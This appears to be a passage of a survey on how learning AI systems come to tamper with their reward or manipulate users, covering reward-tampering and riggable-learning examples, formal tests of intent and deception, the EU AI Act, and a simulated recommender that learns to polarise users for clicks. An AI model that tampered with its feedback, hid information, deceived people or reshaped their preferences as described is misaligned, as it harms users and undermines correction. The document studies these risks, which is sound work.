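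A small grid example illustrates the problem. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the implemented reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between plus one and minus one. An agent that maximises the reward it receives does best by setting both to plus one and then pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

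To call this tampering, somebody has to specify which part of the grid is the reward function and how the designers meant it to change. Here they didn't mean for the agent to walk around the user or touch the switches. A description of the grid and its rewards doesn't include that information. *REALab* (2020) describes a case closer to daily life, in which a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. Getting the user hooked on games may raise the ratings, for the same reason that Russell gives for feeds.

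One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. But if the agent takes into account when planning that its later actions will follow a later reward function, it gains by keeping that function unchanged. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The path runs from the agent's present action through the later reward function and the later action to the reward, much as the assistant's path ran through the report and the task. Everitt and colleagues show that the path disappears if the agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. That agent doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

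Another remedy is *direct learning*, in which the score depends on what the user truly wants and the user's feedback serves only as evidence of that. In the two-question example, the assistant would earn its 10 or 6 points only for choosing the task the user wanted. The neutral question would still earn 7.2. After the leading question, the report would carry no information, so the assistant's best option would be to always choose B, which would earn 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The neutral question would therefore earn 3 points more than the leading one.

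Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under direct learning, a system can gain from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative about the intended reward function. The proof assumes that the feedback affects the state of the world only through the system's actions, that the intended reward function doesn't affect how the world changes, and that rewards don't depend on the feedback.

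Seeking more informative feedback can still be a problem. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forcefully interrogates its user. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that shares the person's goals can gain by hiding information, because the person's choices may then reveal more about what they want. Suppose everyone orders soup when they know it is available. An assistant that doesn't mention the soup can see whether the person orders steak or a vegetable curry, and use that to plan a week's shopping. The assistant has no incentive to hide information for this purpose if the person can communicate their preferences directly, or if they already act in the way that is best for the pair over the whole interaction. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than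 deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs.

Direct learning also depends on the system's model of how feedback relates to preferences. Nobody observes the true preference, so the system can't learn this relation from its own data, and a designer has to supply it. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that people answer leading questions truthfully. The assistant then calculates an expected score of 7.2 for either question, so it has no reason to avoid the leading one. If it asks the leading question and follows the report, its true expected score is 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 = 3.12. Everitt and colleagues point out that the standard assumption, that users pursue what they want roughly rationally, doesn't describe feedback that the system has corrupted.

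The word "tampering" may suggest a deeper change in the person than these examples require. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of language models that learn from users' ratings, instead uses "feedback gaming" when the system exploits flaws in a user's feedback without lastingly changing the user's values. The leading question is feedback gaming in this sense, because it doesn't change which task the person wants.

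### Learning that a system cannot steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) look for properties of a learning process that would stop a system from steering that process. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer fixes the child's reward function. The child gets a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and only 1 under the doctor's.

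They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the world alone settles which reward function is right, and the system's experience is only evidence about the world:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is everything the system has done and observed, and μ is one way the world might be. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which *R* goes with each μ.

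A process is *unriggable* if it meets a weaker condition. Take all the reward functions the system might end up with and average them, weighted by their probabilities. The average must be the same whatever policy the system follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold, as we can see by varying what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The child's learning process |
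|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and each career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, they sometimes disagree, and the child then determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. But this choice can't make banking more likely, so the process is unriggable.

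By these definitions, the assistant in the two-question example can rig what it learns, because its choice of question moves the chance of "A" from 0.3 to 0.9. If the leading question is replaced with one that gets "A" with probability 0.3 whatever the person wants, the process becomes unriggable, and both questions earn 7.2. But the answer to the new question gives no evidence of what the person wants, so they get the task they want only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). An optimal assistant would still ask the new question if it were slightly quicker to ask than the other one.

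Armstrong and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulation. They placed a learning agent on a grid, with the father one step away and the mother two, and defined the mother's answer as correct. With independent answers, the agent learned to ask the father because he was nearer. This policy was worth 5.2 by the agent's own measure, but 2.45 when judged by the mother's answers.

An unriggable process can also lead an agent to do the opposite of what its designers intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. A win for white and a win for black are still equally likely to be the rewarded outcome, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent gains by making the swap, because losing a game deliberately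 is much easier than winning one.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1 point, whichever career follows, and the child knows that she would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child still asks the mother, because that earns 9 points (10 − 1) rather than 1. Yet by either career's reward function, the child would have scored a point more by asking the father and then taking the same career. In another simulation, both parents would say doctor, and an agent that hadn't asked gave equal weight to the two careers. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. An assistant that can predict an unwelcome answer could gain in the same way by never asking the question.

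Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of possible worlds. This offers limited reassurance, because although the system can't influence which reward function is right in the matching process, that function can be one nobody would have chosen. In the example of the parents who answer independently, a world where both say banker is assigned a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

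They also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. A system told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. For the assistant, this would mean scoring the task by what the person would have reported if asked the neutral question. Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea and find that the designer doesn't need to specify how feedback relates to preferences. However, the system has to learn enough about cause and effect to predict feedback that nobody gave.

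Both remedies have a drawback for people who change their minds or notice a mistake late. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system scored on hypothetical feedback may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it in the hypothetical case. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have trouble building a system that responds to later corrections but can't gain by shaping them.

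### When the person is part of the environment

In the cases so far, a person's report or feedback has determined the reward function. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) argues that a recommender's user is instead part of the environment. A reward function that counts clicks stays the same whatever the user comes to think, but the user's opinions help determine what happens after a recommendation. Changing those opinions therefore means tampering with the *transition function*, the rule for how one state of the world leads to the next.

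Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. It is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's opinions. A trained system "exploits" it if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one a system trained the same way would make in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. The second definition is a test for a pursued incentive, and they apply it to a simulated recommender.

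Because of this difference, several remedies for reward tampering don't carry over. Direct learning and hypothetical feedback both require that the hidden quantity the system is learning about doesn't affect the next state of the world. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's opinions and the state is a record of clicks. Opinions unavoidably affect clicks, and the record would be useless for choosing posts if they didn't.

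One remedy that might transfer is for developers to model the user's preferences in advance, then reward the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. A user who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political posts, and nobody yet knows how to distinguish such a change from one the recommender caused.

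The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for detecting the incentive. In the two-question example, we can say either that the report "A" sets a new reward function that gives 10 for task A, or that a fixed reward function gives 10 whenever the task and the report are both A. The leading question yields 9.6 and the neutral one 7.2 under both descriptions. But the person in that example has a true preference that no question can alter, so designers have a stable target. With a recommender, posts can change the opinion that the service is supposed to satisfy.

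*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim at when preferences can change. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them but will want them once he has seen some. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the reward, the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

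Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the optimal policy is to show him only conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewards influence the person may not want or is so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

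*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting the system's policies as well as estimating what is good for the person. The restrictions would cover how far the system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and whether it sets their short-term wants against their longer-term values. The mathematics may not settle how much change is too much, so somebody still has to decide. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. The numbers could be identical if the system were teaching Bob a language that he found tedious until he could read it.

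## From incentive to manipulation: intent, covertness and harm

Few people would call Bob's language lessons manipulation, so what separates them from his conversion to conspiracy theories must be something other than the incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they vary along four axes:

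- *Incentive*: changing the person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or state of mind would raise the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how the change will serve its objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off.

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" (Carroll et al., 2023) examines manipulation that no designer intended. It doesn't settle on one definition, because each of its four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) causes problems whether a definition includes it or leaves it out.

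### Incentives without manipulation, and manipulation without incentives

Carroll, Chan and colleagues use the path test for control incentives to find out whether there is an incentive. They add that an analyst has to look at the whole training setup, including the data, because considering the objective alone can be misleading.

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on the incentive, and a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, manipulate somebody by chance.

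Imitation is a more realistic case. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have already written, including novels and internet posts full of guilt trips and false promises. The model scores better when it reproduces these passages, so it has an incentive to produce manipulative text. But its score depends only on whether it matched the existing text, so no path runs from its output through a reader's mind to the score. The path theorem therefore rules out a control incentive on any reader. The same model may still manipulate someone who later talks to it.

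Carroll, Chan and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to account for a significant part of the manipulation systems learn in practice. If they are right, removing an incentive can prevent a good deal of manipulation, even though incentives aren't part of the meaning of "manipulation".

### When influence is the purpose

Some systems are useless unless they change people. Suppose a tutoring system uses reinforcement learning to order maths exercises, and its reward is the student's later test results. Its diagram has the path exercises → student's beliefs about maths → test results, and with any realistic numbers the system has a control incentive on those beliefs. If designers removed that incentive, training would no longer favour exercises that teach. The student has also agreed to the influence, and may have paid for it.

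One response is to count all intentional influence on users as manipulation, whether or not it does any harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute this view to Krueger and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh and Evans. Its advantage is that an auditor can apply it without deciding which opinions are good for people. But almost every AI system that deals with people influences them, and many are valuable for that reason. The tutoring system would count as a manipulator, and a more effective one the better it taught. The broad rule makes more sense for choosing which systems to examine than for judging them.

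### Intent as the reason for an action

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can be too broad. A system that is learning tries actions more or less at random, and one of these may be covert, harmful and well rewarded. If the system doesn't repeat it, we would probably call it an accident. We need a test for intent that excludes such accidents without assuming the system has a mind.

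Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base theirs on the agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it wouldn't have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that thing. To test this for a set of variables *Y*, work out the values they take under the agent's actual policy π. Then suppose they will take those values whatever the agent does, and see whether some alternative policy π̂ becomes at least as good:

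$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\,U_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

If it does, and no smaller set of variables passes the same test, the agent intends to affect everything in *Y*. The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which builds on this test, gives the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would rather keep the garage if the money were guaranteed. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

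To test for a control incentive, we keep the decision and give *X* the value it would have had under another decision. Here, we keep *X* and change the decision instead. The two tests can give different results. In the basic case of the earlier worked example, there was a control incentive on opinion, and the recommender stirred the user with provocative posts that got 8 clicks. Now suppose the user will be stirred whatever the recommender shows. Balanced posts would get 7 clicks, which is still less than 8, so stirring the user doesn't by itself explain the choice. Adding clicks to the set doesn't help, because fixing clicks at 8 passes the test alone, and the rule about smaller sets then excludes opinion. By this definition, the recommender intends the clicks but doesn't intend to stir the user.

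Suppose we add a node to the diagram for how eye-catching the posts are, which carries their direct effect on clicks. If we fix both the user's opinion and this new variable, balanced posts do as well as provocative ones. If we fix only opinion, balanced posts get 7 clicks. If we fix only the new variable, they get 4, the same number provocative posts would get from a calm user. The two variables therefore form a smallest set, and the recommender now counts as intending to stir the user, although neither the recommender nor the user has changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss similar cases and accept that intention is "very much model dependent". An auditor and a company could therefore use two accurate diagrams and reach opposite conclusions about the recommender's intent.

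Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. For a recommender, we would have to decide whether to compare its feed with no feed or with, say, posts in date order.

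### Which outcomes a system intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward and colleagues, gives a counterexample. A recommender can offer comedy, drama or addictive videos, and users watch anything that is addictive or suits their taste. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward, but the recommender can't make this happen. By the older definition, the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues instead check each case separately and count an outcome as intended only where the system's policy made the difference. They prove that a system can't intentionally cause an outcome that it has no influence over in its own model of the world.

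This definition still doesn't separate good influence from bad. Matching a user's taste and showing addictive videos are both optimal policies in the example, and under either one the recommender intends the user to watch. The definition also leaves out *indirect intent*, a legal notion that covers the almost certain side effects of what somebody intends. A recommender that was almost certain to make its users more extreme, but gained nothing by it, would not count as intending that effect.

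Ward and colleagues' definition refers to the system's beliefs about cause and effect, which are hard to inspect. They therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only for a strictly higher score.

An agent trained on the video game CoinRun shows how intent in this sense can differ from the training incentive. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept heading for the end of the level. So the rewarded outcome, getting the coin, wasn't enough to explain the agent's behaviour.

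Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word but carried on if the user said "apple" instead, which fits an intention to elicit "banana". In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, this would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence alerted it to what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test is hard to apply to a language model because guaranteeing one outcome usually changes something else too.

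### The adaptation test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) vary how actions lead to the outcome, without fixing the outcome itself. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

The simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these figures swap. If the mouse learns about the change and starts going left, it was choosing its direction to get the cheese.

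To apply this to manipulation, we change how posts affect opinion, let the system learn again in the changed world, and compare its new policy with the old one. In the basic case, a well-trained recommender switches to balanced posts once provocative posts no longer stir anyone, because balanced posts are then the best choice. Its earlier choice therefore depended on being able to stir users. In the variant where opinion had no effect on clicks, provocative posts still lead by 6 to 5 after the change. The recommender keeps choosing them, so stirring users was a side effect.

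An auditor who tries only one change and sees no adaptation may have tried the wrong one. In the variant where stirred users click less, balanced posts are best both before and after the change, even though the recommender has an incentive to keep users calm. The recommender switches to provocative posts only if we also make balanced posts stir people, because balanced posts then get 3 clicks and provocative posts get 4.

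The system also needs a chance to learn about the change. Once developers stop training a recommender, its policy usually stays fixed. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the finished policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They make the same point about a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if the heater cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Testing a recommender for intent in this sense therefore means retraining it. That is practical with simulated users, but nobody can change how posts affect real people's opinions and then retrain the system.

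The adaptation test can also detect influence that the path theorem misses. For example, the remedy of rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks is meant to leave no path through the influenced opinion. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers usually build the prediction model from records of what users clicked on. If people reacted differently to posts, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its posts change people, even though its diagram showed no control incentive on opinion. As with the actor and the critic, the path test misleads because another part of the setup adapts, here the rule that produces the score.

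Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest using the adaptation test to measure intent. If a system adjusts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence on a person, the influence looks planned. The tutoring system would pass this test too, since it should choose different exercises for students who learn differently.

### Deception and covertness

Most accounts of deception combine intent with a false belief. Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns a definition of this kind into an algorithm. It finds that a system deceives a target about a statement if, in some case, four conditions hold:

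1. The system intends to cause the target's decision.
2. The target believes the statement.
3. The system doesn't believe it.
4. The statement is false.

A sales program deceives a buyer if it gets them to buy a car they wrongly think is sound and doesn't itself treat the car as sound. It can do this without saying anything false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

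This check is more selective than a test for an incentive. In one experiment, a system could gain only by influencing another agent, so it learned nothing when researchers trained it with a path-specific objective, which gave it no credit for effects through that agent. When they instead used the deception check to block only deceptive behaviour, the system learned the best honest policy.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deception without mentioning intent, as inducing false beliefs that benefit the system. It also argues that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. Incentive analysis can support only a much weaker claim, because even a capable system may not pursue an incentive.

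Manipulation doesn't always involve a false belief, and many accounts rely on covertness instead. People can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They regard influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if people don't.

Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be covert. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that somebody can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it. A guilt trip also isn't coercion in the usual sense, because it leaves the person with more than one acceptable choice. Covertness therefore seems to be a good warning sign of manipulation, but not a requirement for it.

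Covertness is also difficult to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they know what a system is doing to them, but people are often wrong about this, and someone who had noticed nothing may say yes to a leading question. Researchers can also test how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour. Almost nobody would do well on this test with a modern recommender, and even some of the engineers who built it would do badly. It is also unclear what people would need to know. A user may know that software picks the posts but not what the developers trained it to maximise.

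### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To use it, we need to know what would have happened to the person without the action, and researchers have tried to estimate this from how preferences shift naturally. We also need a standard for "better off". If the system has changed what the person wants, the answer may depend on whether we use their old or new preferences.

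In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

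They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The eight objectives they compare differ in which preferences they use to evaluate each moment. In their analysis, a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective rewards influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition is broader than a control incentive because it includes influence that is a side effect.

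| Whose preferences judge each moment | Can it reward unwanted influence? | Example or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | Yes | The system converts Bob to conspiracy theories |
| The person's at the end | Yes | Converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | Yes | The system locks in early views, or pushes the person into a life they will dislike |
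| Those the person would have had without the system | Yes | The person also gets no help in improving on them |
| The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | In most of the examples, the system can only do nothing |
| The person's at that moment, with no regard for later rewards | Yes | Clickbait pays off at once |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Yes | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system may move the person away from it |
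| Every set the person could come to have | No, because none may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often the system can only do nothing |

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can still give an AI assistant a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should encourage him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, and each further moment scores −10 by his new preferences. The assistant still keeps him working as a poet because it counts only his initial preferences, which he no longer holds.

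Making a recommender plan further ahead doesn't reliably reduce manipulation. A recommender that considers only the next click has no incentive to change someone's views slowly, but it will show clickbait. Planning further ahead lets it account for clickbait driving users away, but also gives it time to benefit from changing their views.

The last objective in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence if it satisfies every set of preferences the person could have at least as well as they would be satisfied without the system. The language lessons might qualify if they left the learner better off even by the bored beginner's preferences. Converting Bob doesn't qualify, because it leaves him worse off by his original preferences. When a person's possible preferences conflict strongly, no influence qualifies, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then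 ask whether to build the system at all.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would catch changes that people reject both before and after. It wouldn't settle Alice's case, because she would object beforehand and approve afterwards, and the platform would have a financial interest in which answer counted.

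### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, so courts and regulators need a workable test. Franklin and colleagues examine the version that the European Parliament adopted as its position in June 2023. That version bans systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they have "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act that the EU passed in 2024 likewise requires either the objective or the effect, not both.

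Harm is therefore essential, and the prohibition does not cover the tutoring system. The role of intent is less clear. Either an objective or an effect is enough for the distortion, but the word "purposefully" still applies to the technique. Franklin and colleagues propose explaining "purposefully manipulative" by three of the four axes, so that it describes a system that is rewarded for an outcome, acts to bring it about, and does so in a way that people are largely unaware of. They also criticise the draft for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later, when the link would be difficult to prove.

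Incentive analysis mainly provides evidence about the objective. If a regulator can show that the score depends on users' decisions, and that impairing those decisions raises it by a realistic amount, the company will find it harder to describe the distortion as an accident. A retraining experiment in which the system adapts would be stronger evidence, since it would show that the system's policy depended on the distortion. Neither would prove that anyone made a worse decision or suffered significant harm, which requires evidence about the people affected.

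A company could use the same analysis in its defence, since a missing path can show that the system gains nothing by distorting users' decisions. But the company could still be liable if the system impaired people's judgment as a side effect.

Other areas of law differ on whether intent matters. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, yet courts still treat it as key evidence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies now personalise advertising so finely that they may be unable to recover what a given customer saw. The record of what a company trained its system to maximise may then be easier to obtain than any record of the system's effects.

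## Simulations: when learning systems act on the incentive

Researchers who simulate a recommender's users can write the rules for how they respond to posts, and can read their opinions directly instead of guessing them from clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans used simulated users to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would discover user tampering by itself.

### What the click record leaves out

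Engineers who apply reinforcement learning to recommendation usually describe a user by a record of recent behaviour, such as the kinds of article the user clicked on in the last hour or day. The obvious diagram has a record, a recommendation and a reward at each step. Each record and recommendation determine the next record, and the reward depends on how the record changed. Every path from a recommendation to a reward therefore passes only through click records. Designers want the system to influence those records, so nothing in the diagram looks like manipulation.

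In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a platform. Both saw the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so their records are identical. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on it. The diagram can't represent this difference because it makes the next record depend only on the old record and the recommendation.

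They therefore add a hidden variable θ for the interests that a user's record doesn't capture. One new arrow runs from these interests to the next record, and another from the recommendation to the user's later interests. Together they create a path that the simpler diagram lacked:

recommendation → later interests → later record → reward

By the path theorem, the fuller diagram admits a control incentive on the user's interests. An auditor with the simpler diagram could not have tested for this incentive, because that diagram has no node for the user's interests. The node is easy to omit because the software often has no variable for those interests, so an engineer who draws only what the software stores will leave it out.

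Even if tampering is *learnable*, a trained recommender may not *exploit* it. The test for exploitation is met if, in even one state, the recommender chooses differently from a recommender trained on users who couldn't change. Two training runs that differed only by chance could meet this test, so convincing evidence requires a large, systematic difference.

### A recommender that polarises its users

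In the experiment, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user. Each time it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and it earns a point if the user clicks. There are five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
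| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers, only to counts of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. Whenever it shows a right-wing post to a left-wing user, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing posts affect right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The simulation caps the chance of a click at 0.75, because a user who clicked on everything from one side seemed unrealistic.

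Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender has identified the user as the strong-left one. Showing only left-wing posts would bring an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first would bring only 0.7 expected clicks from those posts, but would raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then bring 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of 17.95. The recommender gains by showing posts the user dislikes because they make the user more likely to click on later posts.

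Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, drawing one of the five users at random for each run of 30 posts. Deep Q-learning is more practical for large platforms, but they used the simple form of the algorithm, which provably converges towards the best policy. A deep learner might have settled on a harmless policy only because it missed a better one. They tested the trained policy 10,000 times on each user.

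With left-wing users, the policy mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts during the first quarter, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, even though these users seldom clicked on them. For the remaining half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users were by then more likely to click on. The pattern was reversed for right-wing users.

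A recommender trained on users with fixed opinions would have no reason to include the middle phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern, but they don't train the comparison recommender that their definition describes. The inference is still strong in such a simple simulation, because showing right-wing posts to a user already known to be left-wing can only lose clicks unless it changes the user's opinions.

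The centrist user never went through a polarising phase and mostly got posts that matched their initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the recommender had recognised that it couldn't influence centrists. It couldn't influence them because the simulation's polarising rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users, so the result isn't a finding about real centrists. The centrist user is still a useful control, because the same training produced no polarising phase for the one user whose preferences posts couldn't change.

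They also tested four users who hadn't appeared in training, including an extreme left-wing one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and 5% of the rest. The same three phases appeared, so the policy had evidently learned to infer a new user's leanings from a few clicks. But the new users followed the same polarising rule as the training users, so the test doesn't show that the recommender could find a different way of changing people.

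### A simple rule that earned about as much

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that shows random posts for the first ten recommendations and then sticks to whichever source has had the best click rate. The baseline earned a similar number of clicks. They think this makes the result more worrying, because the recommender learned to tamper each time they retrained it, even though other policies could do about as well without tampering.

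This result also gives some support to the doubts on the Effective Altruism Forum about the size of the gain. Even though the simulation was designed so that a system would gain by polarising users, a policy that did so deliberately had little advantage over a rule of thumb.

However, the baseline also changes its users. About a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing source. If we again assume a factor of 1.1, these posts raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to about 0.56. The baseline would then average about 13 clicks, provided it identifies the user's favourite source, compared with 10 if the user's opinions had stayed fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a few polarising recommendations by chance. Its score therefore doesn't measure how many clicks a recommender could get without changing its users. Running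 the baseline on users with fixed opinions would measure this.

By the paper's definition, the baseline doesn't exploit tampering, because it would follow the same rule even if posts had no effect on anyone. The polarisation it causes is a side effect of its random phase. A company could not tell the two recommenders apart from click totals alone.

The experiment can't establish that real people respond to posts in this way, since the authors wrote the rule that polarises the users. It does show that a standard algorithm can learn from clicks alone that polarising users increases its reward, without any description of how users change. The path theorem doesn't cover this result.

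### How far ahead the system looks

The recommender could afford the polarising phase because it had many posts left in which to benefit. Take the strong-left user again, and suppose there are *T* recommendations to go. Showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks now. If it multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by *p*, each of the remaining *T* − 1 posts brings 0.4(*p* − 1) more clicks. The right-wing post is therefore worth showing if

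$$0.4\,(p-1)(T-1) > 0.3$$

| Recommendations left | How much one opposing post must raise the chance of later clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 | It never pays |
| 2 | More than 75% |
| 5 | More than 19% |
| 30 | More than 2.6% |

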